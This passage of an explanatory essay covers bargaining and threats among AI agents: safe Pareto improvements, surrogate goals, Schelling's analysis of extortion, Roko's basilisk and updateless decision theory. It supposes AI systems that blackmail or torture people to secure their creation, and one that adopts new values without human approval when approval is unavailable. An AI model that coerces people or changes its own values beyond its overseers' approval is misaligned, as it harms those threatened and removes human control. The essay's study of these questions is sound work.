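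The war leaves the first country with an expected 0.2 and the strong country with 0.6, so both would prefer to split the territory 0.3 to 0.7. But if the strong country admits inspectors, the first can offer it the minimum of 0.6 and also attack its weak point. The strong country therefore does better to stay silent, unlike the sellers with good certificates.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side acts through a device, such as a computer program, that can respond to the other side's device. The second country's device reveals its secrets only if the first country's device is bound to accept the agreed split and not to attack. Otherwise it reveals nothing and carries out a punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome in equilibrium, as long as each player expects at least as much as it could get if the others were punishing it. This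 includes outcomes that avoid all the waste of war.

The result gives an upper limit on what such agents could achieve. It requires them to read each other's devices, prove that what they reveal is true, and make binding commitments. The theorem also allows many equilibria. In the example, any split that gives the strong country between 0.6 and 0.8 is at least as good for both sides as war, and the countries could still race to commit to different splits.

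### Making collisions less costly

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the way agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. It does not require them to agree on what is fair. DiGiovanni imagines two agents negotiating over the values of a future AI system. One will demand half the influence, and the other will demand 80 per cent and set off a doomsday device if refused.

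Each could adopt a program that makes the same demand as before but adds a fallback. If both sides have adopted such programs and still fail to agree, they will try to take over without using the doomsday device, which avoids the worst outcome. Agents could also agree to simulate a war and honour its result instead of fighting a real one.

Another version gives an agent a *surrogate goal*, a new concern meant only to attract threats. For example, someone might come to hate being squirted with a water pistol so much that he would give in to that threat as readily as to a threat against his life. A threatener who found the water pistol slightly easier to use would then threaten him with that instead, and if he carried out the threat, his victim would only get wet. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea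 in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the name in a 2017 blog post. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) examines how to give such goals to agents built on large language models.

None of this works if the agents demand more because conflict has become less harmful. Suppose both drivers in Chicken agree to install soft barriers, so that a crash gives each of them a payoff of −2 instead of −10. Committing to go straight is now worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2, which is better than −1 if p is above 1/3. Drivers who needed 82 per cent confidence to commit would now need only 34 per cent, so they would crash more often. A driver who foresees this may refuse to install the barriers.

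DiGiovanni therefore expects agents to take part only if doing so does not lead others to raise their demands. He considers two versions of this condition. Under *participation independence*, an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not taken part. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. An agent that demands 60 per cent whether or not the other side takes part meets the first condition. But it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 had it known beforehand that the other side would not take part. DiGiovanni leaves open which condition agents would insist on.

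Earlier work by DiGiovanni and colleagues, which the agenda summarizes, gives conditions under which every agent would choose to take part. Under these conditions, no agent ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything the others demanded. In Chicken, each driver would get at least −1, compared with −10 for a crash. But the proof assumes that agents commit independently, can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments, and don't expect agents who stay out to bargain harder against those who take part. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the independence assumption may be unnecessary, but says this needs more careful checking.

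The Center on Long-Term Risk published the agenda in April 2026, after a workshop described in its *Summer Update 2026*. The agenda's main practical concern is that AI systems or their developers could accidentally rule out safe Pareto improvements. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when consulting people is impossible.

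DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, plans tests of whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out these improvements. He says the models he has tried are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, though he calls this evidence anecdotal. Timing may matter especially for surrogate goals, because they arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment.

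## Threats that work only on people who know of them

An agent that puts off thinking about hostile opponents is using an old defence against extortion, being hard to reach. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) points out that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home, and that a kidnapper cannot expect a ransom if he cannot contact the victim's friends or relatives. Children seem to understand this. They avoid a parent's warning glance because, if a child carries on after being visibly warned, the parent must punish her.

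A potential victim can openly cut off communication to avoid being threatened, but she has to do it before the threatener commits himself. If he is already bound to carry out his threat, cutting off communication only ensures that she won't hear of it in time to give in.

### Who has read the letter

Suppose a racketeer mails a shopkeeper a letter threatening to smash her window unless she pays him $1,000. A smashed window would cost her $3,000, and smashing it would cost him $500, counting the risk of arrest. He has staked his reputation on his threats, so he will smash the window if he thinks she has read the letter and refused, but will leave it alone if he thinks the letter never reached her.

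| | He thinks she has read it | He thinks she has not read it |
|---|---|---|
| She has read it | she pays and loses $1,000 | she loses nothing |
| She has not read it | he smashes the window and she loses $3,000 | she loses nothing |

She is worst off if the letter gets lost in the post and he doesn't know it. He loses too, since he pays $500 to punish someone who never had a chance to obey. If she reads the letter without his finding out, she is as safe as if it had never come, and she can move her stock away from the window.

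Because the threatener's belief matters so much, Schelling advises soldiers facing a riot to show that no messages are getting through. They should avoid catching anyone's eye, ignore the jeers and behave as if they cannot tell one rioter from another. A rioter who thought a soldier had understood his threat might feel obliged to carry it out.

### When a threat is worth making

The racketeer has to decide whether to post the letter at all. Let g be his gain if the shopkeeper yields, c the cost of carrying out the threat, and y the probability that she yields. If he is sure to carry out the threat when she does not yield, making it is worth

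y × g − (1 − y) × c

to him. This is positive only if y is greater than c/(g + c). With a gain of $1,000 and a cost of $500, he needs y to be above 1/3. Schelling derives an equivalent condition from the probability that a threat will fail. A threat that succeeds costs the threatener nothing, however terrible it is, because he does not have to carry it out.

If the shopkeeper never gets her post, y is 0 and the racketeer can expect to lose $500. If she is certain to read the letter and would then pay with probability 0.9, he can expect to gain 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 500 = $850. She is worth threatening only because she can learn of the threat. Even if 30 per cent of letters reached her, y would be only 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and he would still lose $95 on average.

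She can read all her post and still get the same protection if he knows that she never pays. Her policy of refusal brings y back to 0, so he has no reason to write to her.

The policy protects her only if he can tell that she has it. Suppose he writes to every shop in town, knowing that 40 per cent will pay but not which ones. He makes an average of 0.4 × 1,000 − 0.6 × 500 = $100 per shop, so he keeps writing, and a shopkeeper who refuses loses $3,000 instead of $1,000. Refusals will stop him only when fewer than a third of the shops pay.

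A law against paying could change the whole town's behaviour at once. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an online selection of passages from the book, includes his remark that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect potential victims. A fine of more than $2,000, if certain to be imposed, would make every shopkeeper prefer a broken window to giving in to the threat.

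The racketeer can respond by reducing what a failed threat costs him. Schelling shows that threatening a chance of punishment can be better than threatening certain punishment. If the racketeer threatens to smash the window with a probability of 0.4, refusing costs a shopkeeper $1,200 on average, so she still has reason to pay. His average cost when she refuses falls to $200, so he now needs only one shop in six to pay.

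Threats also fail when the threatener cannot check whether his victim obeyed. In a secret ballot, voters cannot prove how they voted, so any punishment would be unrelated to their votes. A threat therefore gives them no reason to vote differently, even if they hear it.

### A threat that nobody has sent

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument about a much stranger threat on LessWrong, a community blog founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The argument became known as *Roko's basilisk*, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing it would supposedly put someone in danger. Yudkowsky deleted the post, but the Alignment Forum page *Roko's basilisk* quotes its central passage.

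Roko imagined a powerful and benevolent AI system whose goal was Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further. Such a system would want people to have created it as soon as possible. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about threats to humanity's survival but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. Anyone who foresaw this would have a reason to give more. Roko thought the system would particularly target people who had considered his argument, because they were the most likely to predict what it would do.

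The threat would have to work backwards in time. Suppose Alice lives long before Bob, a computer program, but has a complete copy of his code. She can see that he will do things she likes if she leaves him money, and things she hates if she doesn't. Bob can then influence Alice before he exists. But if he followed causal decision theory, she could see from his code that he would not punish her, because her choice would already be in the past. Roko therefore relied on *timeless decision theory*, which Yudkowsky had proposed earlier, and under which Bob would take into account that Alice had been predicting him.

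The argument has four premises:

1. An agent of this kind will exist.
2. It will be able to tell who knew of the idea and what they did about it.
3. Punishing those who knew and did not help will serve its aims.
4. People who learn of the idea will change their conduct because of it.

If all four are true, someone who learns of the idea risks a punishment they would otherwise have escaped. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI system with this goal, though people often describe the argument as an attempt to frighten readers into donating.

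### Why would it carry out the punishment?

Yudkowsky considers premise 3 the most obvious weakness. Once the agent exists, people have already given whatever they were going to give. Punishing them would use up resources and could not make its creation happen any sooner. The racketeer faces the same problem after a shopkeeper refuses, but he has other shopkeepers to frighten. An agent that wanted only to be created would have no such reason to protect its reputation.

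This objection is decisive if the agent follows causal decision theory. An agent that follows an updateless decision theory might still punish people if that was its best policy. Yudkowsky accepts that the objection is weaker against such theories, including his own.

But an updateless agent would also have to compare punishing with not punishing. Let y₁ be the probability that a person who knows of the idea helps if the agent's policy is to punish, and y₀ the probability that she helps if its policy is not to. The advantage of punishing, for each such person, is

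(y₁ − y₀) × g − (1 − y₁) × c

The shopkeeper would never send the racketeer money without a threat, so in her case y₀ is 0 and the formula is the same as before. People who read Roko's post could not inspect the code of a machine that nobody had designed, so their fear would have been the same even if the machine was never going to punish anyone. For them y₁ and y₀ are equal, and the agent would lose something by punishing and gain nothing. If one reader in a thousand helped out of fear, the agent would get that help whether or not it punished the other 999.

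Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2014. A blackmailing AI system would gain most by making people believe in the punishment and then not carrying it out. A person would need very detailed knowledge of how the system reasoned to rule out such a bluff. Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they tried to be.

Even with such knowledge, one person's help might be worth very little. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, the novelist Charles Stross argues that if the agent arises by repeatedly improving earlier systems, people alive now will contribute only very indirectly to its creation. If g is small, the agent needs a higher probability that the person will yield, though c might also be tiny for an agent with vast resources. The RationalWiki article is hostile to LessWrong but collects many of the objections.

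Premise 2 is more plausible for some people than for others. Anyone who discussed the idea in public left a record that the agent might find. The agent would have much more trouble identifying someone who read about the idea and said nothing. If she had died, it could punish only a simulated copy of her, and RationalWiki objects that an accurate copy would require information that no longer exists. The threat would also influence her only if she cared about the copy's suffering as if it were her own.

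### Refusal and rival agents

Premise 4 is the one a reader can make false herself. If she would refuse to help no matter what the agent threatened, and the agent can predict this, it gains nothing from a policy of punishing her. Learning of the idea then harms her no more than reading the racketeer's letter harms a shopkeeper who is known never to pay. In his first reply to Roko, Yudkowsky recommended accepting deals across time that benefit both sides and ignoring all attempts at blackmail. Ignoring blackmail would also protect a homeowner from XOR blackmail, where the letter's arrival depends on what she would do.

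The Alignment Forum article endorses refusal as the best general response, but notes that nobody has formally defined an equilibrium without blackmail. The town full of shopkeepers also suggests that refusal might not always work. If many people gave in and the agent could not tell them from those who refused, it might punish refusers as well. But such an agent would predict people far less accurately than the one Roko described, and it would still need people to predict its policy correctly.

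Little evidence suggests that many people would give in. A 2016 survey of people connected with LessWrong asked whether they had ever felt anxious about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 who answered, 79.4 per cent said no, 11.8 per cent said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 8.8 per cent said yes. RationalWiki, which reports these figures, cautions that the participants were self-selected. The survey is also limited because it asked about anxiety, which need not change what anyone does.

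Roko claimed to have acted on the argument without giving away everything he had. His post suggested buying a lottery ticket and committing to donate any winnings, and when a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure". On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of the buyer in a parallel branch of the universe would win, and Roko thought this might satisfy the agent.

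The remaining premise is that this particular agent will exist. It would have to be benevolent enough to care about saving lives and still be willing to torture people for giving too little. Yudkowsky says the probability that an AI system sharing human values would do this is about zero, and that if he expected a design to do it, he would build a different one.

It is also easy to imagine a rival with the opposite demand, such as a machine that hates existing and punishes everyone who helped to create it. Let p be the probability of an agent that punishes people for not helping, q the probability of one that punishes them for helping, D the harm that either would do, and h the cost of helping. Helping is then worth

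(p − q) × D − h

If there is no reason to think p is greater than q, helping is a loss however large D is. This is a familiar reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and what one gives up is finite. The objection is that a different god might punish the same belief. According to RationalWiki, Roko himself made the comparison in 2020 and accepted that his argument was open to the same reply.

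This reply is weak on its own. If D is a trillion and p exceeds q by one in a billion, helping is worth 1,000 − h, which could easily be positive. Someone who thinks an AI system would be slightly more likely to punish its opponents than its makers could still feel threatened. The objections to premises 3 and 4 are better replies to her, because they remove the first kind of agent's reason to punish anyone. The argument fails mainly because nobody can predict the agent well enough for its policy to influence them, and anyone able to do so would do better to refuse.

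### The ban and what it did

Roko published the post on 23 July 2010. In it he mentioned that someone at the Singularity Institute, the research organization behind LessWrong, had worried about such punishment so much that they had terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky replied the following day, according to the anthropologist Beth Singler, who discusses the episode as a form of implicit religion in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*.

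He called Roko an idiot and told readers, in capital letters, not to think about superintelligent blackmailers "in sufficient detail", because only that could give them a motive. In the calculation above, someone who could predict an agent accurately might raise y₁ above y₀. He also doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about them that way would know the necessary details. He then deleted the post and its comments and banned the topic.

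Roko left the site. He later wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas, and estimated the probability of harm at about 1 in 500.

The ban drew far more attention to the argument than the post had. For several years RationalWiki was the main source of information about the argument, which the magazine *Slate* called "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" in 2014. Many outsiders concluded that LessWrong's users believed it. The Alignment Forum article, which began as a page on LessWrong's own wiki, says that commenters broadly rejected the argument at the time and that those who claim otherwise have cited no evidence beyond the deletions. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015.

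The two wikis come from opposite sides of the dispute, but both say the ban backfired. RationalWiki adds that the ban made refutations harder to find, because the deleted comments contained many counterarguments. RationalWiki's editors began to get emails from distressed readers who could not discuss the idea on LessWrong.

Yudkowsky has since said that he never thought Roko's version was right, but feared that some unknown variant might work. Since he saw no possible benefit in exposing people to the idea, he thought it was wrong to post it even if the danger was very unlikely. He was also angry that Roko had published the argument despite believing it might work. One can accept these reasons and still think the argument is unsound.

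His claim that there was no benefit is less convincing. Roko was warning that a proposed goal for AI systems might lead them to torture people, and if he was right, their designers would have wanted to know. But he could have told them privately. He also knew that a similar idea had already given someone nightmares, which can happen even if the argument is unsound and no such AI is ever built. That was a good reason to keep the idea off a public site, or at least to publish it with the objections.

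The ban is harder to defend. Once the idea was circulating, the ban could no longer keep people from learning of it, but it did keep worried readers from learning why the argument fails. In his typology of information hazards, the philosopher Nick Bostrom advises that the best response is often to carry on as though there were no hazard. Yudkowsky later called removing the post "a huge mistake". Even in 2014, though, he said he was withholding some of his objections in case the ones he had given were flawed, so nobody else could check the ones he withheld.

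## Deciding in advance how to use what you learn

A shopkeeper who is known never to give in to extortion can safely read all her post, because she decided how to respond to threats before any arrived. *Updatelessness* applies the same defence to everything an agent might learn. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best according to its earlier probabilities, whatever it has learned since.

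### The coin that has already landed

The standard example is *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor who never lies tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands tails, he predicts whether she would have paid after heads, and gives her $1,000 if so.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 1,000 = $450 to her, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once she has seen heads, paying just loses her $100. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, she should commit to paying before the toss if she can, but refuse after seeing heads if she hasn't committed. If she can either give a binding answer before the toss or wait until she has seen the coin, waiting costs her $450 on average, even though what she learns from the coin is true.

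Paying can be the better choice even if the predictor is far from perfect. If he is right about her with probability r, paying is worth 500r − 50 and refusing is worth 500(1 − r), so paying is better whenever r is above 0.55.

Philosophers who study plans that unfold over time distinguish three ways of choosing, and the mugging separates them:

| Way of choosing | Before the toss | After heads | Average result |
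|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | plans to pay | refuses | $0 |
| Sophisticated | foresees that she would refuse, and plans accordingly | refuses | $0 |
| Resolute | plans to pay | pays | $450 |

The sophisticated chooser never breaks a plan, so nobody can accuse her of inconsistency over time. But she would spend up to $450 on a device that forced her to pay. Defenders of updatelessness think a good theory of choice should not leave an agent wanting such a device. A critic can answer that this assumes what the defenders need to prove, since many sensible people restrict their own later choices, for example by locking away the biscuits.

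Updatelessness is close to resolute choice but also applies when the agent never made a plan. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* presents this kind of advice as "cooperating with your past self", which makes it easier to accept when the past self did make a plan. But the mugger may first appear after the toss, to an agent who has never thought about such offers. A resolute chooser then has no plan to keep, while an updateless agent still pays because she would have agreed to if someone had asked her before the toss.

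### A digit of pi instead of a coin

The predictor can replace the coin with a digit of pi that neither of them knows, say the trillionth. If the digit is even, he asks her for $100. If it is odd, he pays her $1,000, provided she would have handed over the $100 had it been even. To show that he has not picked a digit he knows to be even, he can let her choose the position before he explains the game. She thinks even and odd are equally likely, so before she learns the digit, a policy of paying is again worth $450 on average.

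With a coin, she loses the $450 by looking, but here she can lose it by doing arithmetic, without observing anything. Suppose she would refuse to pay if she knew the digit was even, and the predictor takes this into account. If she works out the digit before he calls, he has no reason to give her anything, whether the digit is odd or even.

The digit might also be useful to her, because a quiz show might offer her $200 for saying correctly whether it is even. Guessing would win her $100 on average, so knowing the answer adds $100. If the quiz has probability q and the mugging has probability m, calculating the digit is worth 100q − 450m. She should calculate it only if the quiz is at least four and a half times as likely as the mugging. If she knew that only the quiz was coming, she could calculate it safely, but people seldom know in advance which facts will matter, or to whom.

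An updateless agent does not have to make this choice. She can calculate the digit, win the quiz, and still pay the predictor if the digit is even.

### Why an updateless agent need not fear facts

Yudkowsky draws a general conclusion from such cases. He objects to descriptions of updateless agents as creatures that refuse to learn. For them, he says, learning means reacting to each new fact as their past self would have wanted, so they should never need to stay ignorant of anything. The argument behind this extends Savage's remark that a person can ignore an observation:

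1. Any policy open to an agent who does not look is also open to one who does, because she can act the same way whatever she sees.
2. An updateless agent ranks the policies by her earlier probabilities and carries out the best one, even when she would otherwise want to depart from it.
3. If other people respond only to her policy, and not to whether she has looked, her best policy with the information is at least as good as her best policy without it.

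Good's theorem fails in the mugging because the agent who has seen heads uses her new probabilities to choose, and the predictor foresees this. Step 2 removes the problem.

Yudkowsky allows one exception, an opponent who punishes the agent just for learning something and hurts himself by doing so. Step 3 excludes such opponents, along with others who may lose nothing. One of these others is the predictor with the black and white boxes, who leaves less money for someone he expects to look out of the window. Even an updateless agent should avoid looking out of that window. The exception is narrow, though, because most people who exploit what others know care about how those others will act on it.

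### Soto's reply

Martín Soto, who has worked on updatelessness with Abram Demski, wrote the essay that Yudkowsky was criticizing. He agrees that an updateless agent can learn whatever she likes, and says he was partly caricaturing when he described agents as "scared" of information. He worries about how she decides which of her later acts may depend on which facts. She has to decide this from her *prior*, the probabilities she holds before she learns the facts.

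An agent who lets her act depend on a fact can respond well to it, but she also gives some control over her act to anyone who can arrange the fact or foresee her response. In the game of Chicken, the right response to a driver who has thrown out his steering wheel depends on whether most such drivers did it because they expected her to give way, or did it without predicting her response. She sees the same thing in both cases, so she has to rely on her prior about which is more common, and no list of safe and unsafe facts can be right for every prior.

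Two updateless drivers with different priors may also choose policies that make them crash, especially if a commitment race has led them to choose with very little thought.

The two positions are compatible. Yudkowsky claims that information does not harm an agent who acts on her prior, as judged by that prior. Soto asks how well she will actually do if her prior is poor or her opponents have different priors.

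### Learn everything, then act as if you had not

One of Soto's readers proposed a simple fix, in which the agent learns all she can, uses a fact when that helps, and otherwise acts as though she did not know it. A programmer could build this into a machine by attaching a warning to some facts, or by having a sealed-off program process the information and report only what is true and useful.

The game of Chicken shows what is wrong with the proposal. Suppose she sees that the other driver is going straight and asks whether using this fact would help. It would, because swerving is better than crashing. But if he knows that she decides this way, he goes straight and she swerves, just as she would have without the rule. She could instead ask whether, by her prior, it would have helped to be a driver who uses such facts. If she therefore ignores them, she may avoid being bullied, but she will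 also crash into a driver who really cannot turn.

The sealed-off program does no better. Suppose it reports "he has swerved" but holds back "he is going straight". When it reports nothing, she can work out that he is going straight, just as buyers can work out why a seller won't show his certificate. She would have to decide, before switching the program on, to ignore its silence too.

Soto describes the difficulty as a regress. She needs some procedure for choosing which facts to use. If the procedure takes account of all the facts, then all of them can influence what she does, and others can exploit this. If it takes account of none, she wastes what she has learned. She can use a procedure that takes account of only some facts, but then she needs a way to choose which, and the same question comes up again. The regress stops only at a choice she made before learning the facts, that is,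 at her prior.

The regress therefore shows that a procedure's success depends on assumptions she cannot check without using the information she is trying to protect herself from, not that every procedure will do badly. In counterfactual mugging the repair works perfectly, since the agent knows the rules and the odds and can see which policy was best before the toss. Soto accepts that it might also work for the priors that people or machines actually have, but he objects to the claim that it must work for all of them.

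The same reader also made a stronger suggestion. If an agent calculates that learning a true fact would hurt her, she has found a situation in which she expects to respond badly, and she can change her policy for that situation now. For example, a homeowner who wants to burn the termite letter unread can fix the problem by resolving not to pay. But she must still choose the new policy using her current beliefs.

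### Accepting calculations but not observations

If full updatelessness relies too heavily on the prior, an agent could update on some kinds of fact and not others. One natural option is to update on what she works out by calculation, but respond to observations as her earlier self would have wished. She would then pay the mugger who tosses a coin but refuse the one who uses a digit of pi.

A critic of Soto's essay who favours this compromise accepts the loss, reasoning that muggings based on mathematics should be rare. The advantage is that the agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. A commenter on Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) similarly thinks agents should rely on their priors about physics but learn about logic.

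Soto doubts that the line is sharp, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that truths of logic can be cleanly separated from truths about the world. Another critic answers that the difference is real, because someone with unlimited computing power could work out every digit of pi without leaving her chair but would still have to look at the coin to see how it landed.

Even if the line is sharp, it may be in the wrong place for bargaining. Suppose a driver's policy is to go straight whatever she sees. If she watches her opponent go straight, she goes straight too. But if she works out from his computer code that he will go straight, she treats this as a calculation, updates on it, and swerves. He can therefore beat her by being easy to predict. Soto raises this objection too, arguing that the compromise is safe only if other agents do not take advantage of what she works out.

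### Possibilities nobody had thought of

A prior can also be bad because it leaves out a possibility. For example, players of a board game may discover halfway through that a rule they had never heard of forbids the move they were planning. Conditionalization can't fix this, because it only shifts probability between possibilities the agent has already considered.

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when she becomes aware of possibilities she hadn't considered. A *closed-minded* agent sticks to her old policy. An *open-minded* agent asks what prior she should have started with if she had been aware of everything she is aware of now, then follows the policy that would have been best from that prior. They worry that early AI systems might bind themselves to a policy before they have thought of important possibilities, such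 as an opponent with an unfamiliar idea of fairness.

Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who knows her policy. She sees his move before making hers. If she goes straight and he swerves, she gets 0. If he goes straight, she gets −1 by swerving and −10 by going straight and crashing. A normal predictor chooses his best response to her policy, so he swerves if she would go straight whatever he does, and goes straight if she would swerve in response.

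1. At first Alice thinks all predictors are normal. Going straight regardless is worth 0 and giving way is worth −1, so she adopts the policy of going straight.
2. To her surprise, he goes straight. It now occurs to her that he might be a "crazy" predictor, who goes straight whatever her policy is.
3. Let c be the probability that she thinks she should have given to this at the start. Going straight regardless would then have been worth −10c, because she would crash only into crazy predictors. Giving way would have been worth −1, because both kinds would go straight and she would swerve.
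4. She should therefore swerve if c is above 1/10, and carry on if it is below.

If Alice decides that c should have been 0.2, going straight was worth −2, so she swerves. If she decides on 0.05, it was worth −0.5, so she drives on. A normal predictor would have foreseen this policy and swerved, so as she drives on she can be certain that the predictor is crazy and that they will crash. She does so anyway because open-minded updatelessness is still a form of updatelessness. She revises what her prior should have been, but she does not update on what she has seen the predictor do.

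Her open mind also lets a normal predictor exploit her. If he knows that the thought of crazy predictors would make her give way, he can go straight in order to make her think of them. She then gets −1 where a closed-minded driver would have got 0. Macé and colleagues consider a version in which she refuses to change her policy whenever changing it would let someone exploit her in this way. With c at 0.2, she does better by 1 against the 80 per cent of predictors who are normal and worse by 9 against the 20 per cent who are crazy, so on average she loses 1 by refusing.

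They show that no version can always have both advantages, and prefer the one that is sometimes exploitable. That seems right if Alice trusts her revised prior, because the calculation already includes the loss she accepts from normal predictors. It is less clear that she should trust it, since they leave open how she should arrive at c, and a predictor who can suggest new possibilities to her may also be able to make them sound more likely than they are. One popular rule keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same when a new one appears, but critics point out that discovering the new one can be evidence about which of the old ones is true.

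An open-minded agent might also decide to close her mind by committing to a fixed policy. Macé and colleagues mention that other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. In that case, the pressure to commit early returns.

### An updateless agent who cannot learn

Demski's defence of open-mindedness starts with a mugger who returns every week to ask an agent for another $100, always because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, he would have paid her $10,000 for each week in which she would have handed over the $100. Before the toss, each week's deal was worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. That figure never changes, so an updateless agent pays every time he asks. By the hundredth week she has lost $10,000 for the sake of an outcome that she has known for nearly two years didn't happen.

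Several commenters were unconvinced, and one pointed out that this is a single mugging paid in instalments. Demski came to find another of his examples more persuasive. In it, the agent's prior gives some probability to Lizard World, where powerful lizards reward anyone whose policy is to refuse such muggings on Earth. Suppose she starts with a 1 per cent probability of being in Lizard World and a 99 per cent probability of being on Earth, where she faces the original $1,000 offer. Paying on Earth is worth 0.99 × 450 = $445.50 to her in advance. If the lizards' reward is above $44,550, refusing is worth more, so she will refuse even after a lifetime on Earth without seeing a lizard.

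Puzzles like counterfactual mugging hide this problem because whoever sets the puzzle supplies the prior. A real agent has to learn what situation she is in, so she needs to start with many possibilities in mind, and some of them will be as silly as the lizards.

A commenter objected that ordinary agents have the same problem, since someone might start out confident that God rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski thinks the problem is worse for updateless agents, because they give Lizard World the same weight whatever they see, while an agent who updates can at least rule it out by looking around. Another commenter suggested that worlds rewarding opposite policies might cancel out, like the rival machines in the reply to Roko. Demski conceded that he had overstated how often the problem would arise, but he doubts that everything would cancel.

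His tentative remedy is *Eventual Learning*, in which the agent stays updateless about recent facts but eventually updates on each one. Suppose, for example, she updates on each fact after a year. She pays the weekly mugger 52 times, losing $5,200, and then stops. If the coin had landed the other way, he would have given her 52 payments of $10,000, so before the toss her policy had an expected value of 0.5 × 520,000 − 0.5 × 5,200 = $257,400. If he tossed a new coin every week, she would pay every time she lost, because she would not yet have updated on the latest toss. After a year on Earth, she could also stop taking the lizards into account.

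Soto describes a similar arrangement, in which a small, slow reasoner sets policies for a faster, better-informed one. The slow reasoner also learns, so no policy is permanent.

The drawback is that before the toss, the agent would have wanted to go on paying for longer than a year. This gives her a reason to rebuild herself so that she never updates. In 2024 Demski replied that nobody had proved that updateless agents would keep their own way of choosing, and that an agent with a foolish prior might well abandon it. A commenter argued that they often would not keep it, because a choice made now may be evidence about different things from a choice made later. For example, a programmer's decision about how a machine should act is mostly evidence about other people, while the same decision made by the machine a thousand years later is mostly evidence about other machines.

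In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) have since sketched some basic conditions under which several kinds of updateless agent would stay as they are. Demski had already accepted that such results need assumptions, possibly including the assumption that deciding to act later is evidence about the same things as acting.

Demski's deeper defence is that people do not know exactly what their own priors are, or should be. Suppose programmers want a machine to share their prior and have narrowed it down to two candidates. They cannot tell which is correct, but the machine could find out. They would surely want it to do so and use the answer, instead of giving both candidates equal weight forever. He thinks people are in much the same position as this machine.

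A critic who took up Soto's line of argument objected that some opponent might exploit that kind of update too, and that nobody can tell in general which updates are safe. The agent must therefore either update and risk falling into a trap, or not update and be stuck with her prior. Demski answered that over many muggings she can pay some of the time and get part of the benefit of each approach. The critic replied that this only spreads the choice over several cases, since she must still do one or the other in each. Both are right, and the practical question is how many times to pay. Eventual Learning does not specify a delay, and the one-year delay in the example above was arbitrary.

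### Bargaining between possibilities

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) offers a more definite way to divide the gains. Suppose the builders of a powerful machine know that people value either puppies or rainbows, and think the two equally likely. Once the machine is running, it can quickly find out which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. An updateless machine sensibly chooses here to make whichever people turn out to value. Before the machine finds out, that plan has an expected value of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95, which is more than the plan of making only puppies or only rainbows.

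The trouble starts if people's values reach beyond the actual world. Someone who loves puppies might also want the machine to be one that would have made puppies if people had valued rainbows. Demski calls such values *nosy neighbors*. If both possible sets of values are fully nosy, each counts what the machine would do in both worlds:

| The machine's policy | If people value puppies | If people value rainbows | Average |
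|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

An updateless machine now makes rainbows even after it has learned that people want puppies.

Demski's solution is to treat the possibilities as parties to a negotiation. If they fail to agree, the machine does what an agent that updates would do, which is to make what people value. It does something else only if that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, as in the Nash bargaining solution. In this example, any change that gives more to one party takes something from the other, so they can't make a deal and the machine makes what people value. In other cases the parties could trade, and the machine would get some of the benefits of updatelessness without making any party worse off.

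A commenter objected that if both sets of values really are nosy, the machine should make rainbows, since they take fewer resources to make. Demski agrees if the even odds describe what people value, but not if they describe ignorance about it. In the second case, people who want puppies would get a universe full of rainbows, which the machine could easily have avoided.

Demski acknowledges that the method has flaws. If one party wants exactly the opposite of another, no deal can benefit both. The product of the gains is never above zero, so the method gives the machine no reason to prefer a deal that would help everyone else. This would often happen with a very broad set of possibilities, but an agent needs a broad set to learn. A commenter noticed another problem, which is easier to fix. Multiplying two losses gives a positive number, so the rule has to exclude deals that leave both parties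 worse off.

### What the dispute comes down to

Few people in this debate now think an updateless agent must avoid information. The main disagreements are over how much to trust the beliefs an agent has before it learns much, and whether capable agents with different starting beliefs would find compatible policies.

Soto argues that even very intelligent agents might not manage this, because some tasks do not get easier with intelligence. A better Go player finds it easier to beat a human, but not to beat a copy of itself. More capable bargainers can find better ways both to cooperate and to cheat. He thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligent agents would settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

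It is also unclear which kind of agent would do better in the long run. An agent that commits to going straight may not survive if its prior is wrong. One that always responds to what others do will avoid crashes, but may lose most of what it has to agents that exploit it. Soto considers the question open, and nobody in this debate has tested it by experiment.

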